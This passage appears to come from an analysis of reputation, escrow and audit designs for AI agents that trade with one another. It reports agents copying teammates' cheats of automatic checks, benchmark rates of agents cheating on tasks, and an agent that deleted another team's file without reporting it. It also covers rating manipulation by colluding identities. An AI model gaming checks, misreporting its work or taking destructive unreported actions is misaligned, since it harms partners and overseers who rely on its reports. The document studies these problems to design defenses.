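Another way to save money is to check only when someone complains. In one scheme from the *ERC-8004* discussion, escrow pays out after a set time unless the buyer disputes it. If a dispute costs $50, a buyer has reason to dispute a $300 loss but not a $30 one. An opportunist could therefore cheat a thousand partners out of $30 each without provoking a dispute, so a system that relies on complaints still needs some random audits.

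Very small deals aren't worth auditing individually. Xiong and colleagues estimate that, among agents on the Base blockchain whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received only 70 cents in total. Buyers and sellers at that scale have to rely on automatic records and on patterns over many deals, such as whether withdrawals follow falls in price.

### Keeping reasons private

The true reason for a withdrawal can be confidential. For example, the company may be short of cash, or its manager may suspect the grower of fraud without being sure. If agents had to publish their reasons, some would reveal secrets and others would probably lie, as the agents in *Trilemma* did.

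An agent should therefore be able to answer "stopped by my principal, details withheld" without a penalty for evasiveness. The company publishes a hash of the details and gives the details themselves to an auditor only if there is an audit. If the details are a short, predictable phrase, anyone can discover them by hashing likely phrases and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the details before hashing them prevents this.

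If the agent publicly notes that it withdrew because of pesticide, the note damages the grower's reputation before anyone has checked the tests. An opportunist could also justify its own defection by blaming its partner, as with false gossip. The grower should see the accusation and have a chance to answer it before it becomes public.

A registry that published exposed cheats in full might also teach other agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that worked on shared tasks and could see each other's submissions. Most agents copied a teammate's method of cheating an automatic check even when the cheat was labeled as rejected. False excuses are a different kind of cheating, but detailed accounts of them might spread in the same way. The registry could publish the verdict and show the method only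 to auditors.

### Appeal and recovery

ERC-8183 lets the client act as its own evaluator. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion points out that such a client can reject honest work and take its money back, leaving the provider with no recourse. The juice company could therefore disguise its withdrawal as a complaint about quality. It would reject sound fruit, recover its $2,000 and buy from the cheaper grower, and the record would suggest that the first grower had failed.

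Independent evaluators can also go wrong. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion describes an evaluator that gave a provider a D and a rejection because the provider's account was a randomly generated test wallet with no history. The evaluator had looked mainly at the account's past behaviour. An evaluator that looked at the quality of the work would have reached the opposite verdict, and neither client nor provider could tell in advance which method would be used. Both sides should agree on the evaluator's method when they make the deal.

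Under AgentBond, three reviewers would examine a disputed job and two would have to agree. If each reviewer errs in 10% of cases, independently of the others, a majority errs in only 2.8%. Three copies of the same language model are unlikely to err independently, so the majority's error rate could stay close to 10%. Appeals also cost money. A deposit refunded after a successful appeal would make frivolous appeals expensive, but a poor claimant may need someone else to advance it.

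ERC-8004 offers two partial remedies for an unfair rating. The rater can revoke it, which removes it from the average, or anyone can attach a response. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* gives the example of an agent showing that it paid a refund. But a response leaves the average unchanged, so an agent that compensated its partner looks no better to anyone who reads only the score. Revocation is up to the rater, so a grower could demand far more than $300 to revoke a rating. An independent reviewer should be able to set a rating aside.

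Even deserved bad marks should lose weight eventually, because an agent that can never recover has no reason to behave well. The leading eight norms allow a player to recover with one act of help, which is too easy here because an opportunist could make up for a broken $2,000 deal with a $5 purchase. Recovery should require completed deals with several unrelated partners that together are worth about as much as the broken one. Old entries can stay visible, since nobody can delete them from a blockchain, while the score gives them less and less weight.

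### New identities and colluding raters

All these rules fail if an agent with a bad record can register again. It may not need to if it already has other identities. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's own agent, which has a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains, with no proof on the blockchains that they belong to the same agent. An opportunist could ruin one score and keep trading under another. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so someone could buy one with a good record.

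A system can make new identities less useful by limiting how much partners risk on a newcomer. This is hard on honest newcomers, as the D grade for the empty test wallet shows, so newcomers should have other ways to earn trust, such as posting a bond or getting an established company to vouch for them and share the loss if they cheat. *AgentValve* (2026) takes a related approach in which honest agents extend limited amounts of trust to partners. A group of fake identities cannot get more total trust from honest agents by adding members or having them vouch for each other.

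Ratings are easy to fake. On each of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90 out of 100. Submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Lowering another agent's average is just as cheap, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

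Xiong and colleagues also looked for *Sybils*, multiple identities controlled by one person, by tracing which accounts had first received money from the same source. This method flagged 74% of raters on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of rated agents on Base would have no ratings left. A shared source of money doesn't prove collusion, since a business might fund accounts for many separate customers, but the figures are high enough to make the raw scores useless for deciding whom to trust.

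They recommend using a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average, limiting each rater's influence, and grouping accounts by the principal behind them. They also recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or task, evidence that between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on the three blockchains lacked. This requirement would stop people from rating agents they have never dealt with, but two colluding agents could still pass a dollar back and forth and praise each other every time. Ratings should therefore count for more when they come from unconnected partners who had real money at stake.

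Tying every account to a principal conflicts with privacy, because companies may not want rivals to know which agents are theirs. A registrar could keep the names confidential and reveal only whether two accounts have the same principal. The registrar would then have a good deal of power, and the arrangement would have the same advantages and risks as any shared assessor.

### How much to suspect a particular model

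When an agent has no record of its own, a grower might judge it by the language model it runs on. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested, including several that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports:

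| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter, even though the individual figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%). But the test doesn't measure whether agents break agreements. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. An agent that takes such shortcuts may also drop a grower for a better price, but nobody has shown how closely the two behaviors are correlated. Such figures also omit cheating that testers fail to notice, so AISI, the British institute behind the test of five models, treats its rates as lower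 bounds.

How often a model cheats also depends on its surroundings. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The same model could therefore be trustworthy in one company's system but not in another's.

Even with an exact rate of opportunism, the grower could not tell how suspicious a particular withdrawal is, because legitimate withdrawals are more common at some companies than at others. A strong prior belief about an agent can also outweigh the evidence in a case. Suppose a grower took the tracker's rates as the chance that a withdrawal was opportunistic, and that 90% of legitimate withdrawals but only 10% of opportunistic ones come with a convincing stop record. A Gemini 3.8 Flash agent *with* such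 a record would still have a 16% chance of being an opportunist, while a GPT-6.2 Astra agent *without* one would have a 7% chance. The grower would therefore suspect an honest company using the first model more than a dishonest one using the second, even if only the honest company had a convincing record. The tracker is more useful for deciding how often to audit a new agent, or how much to risk on its first deal, than for judging whether it had a good reason to withdraw.
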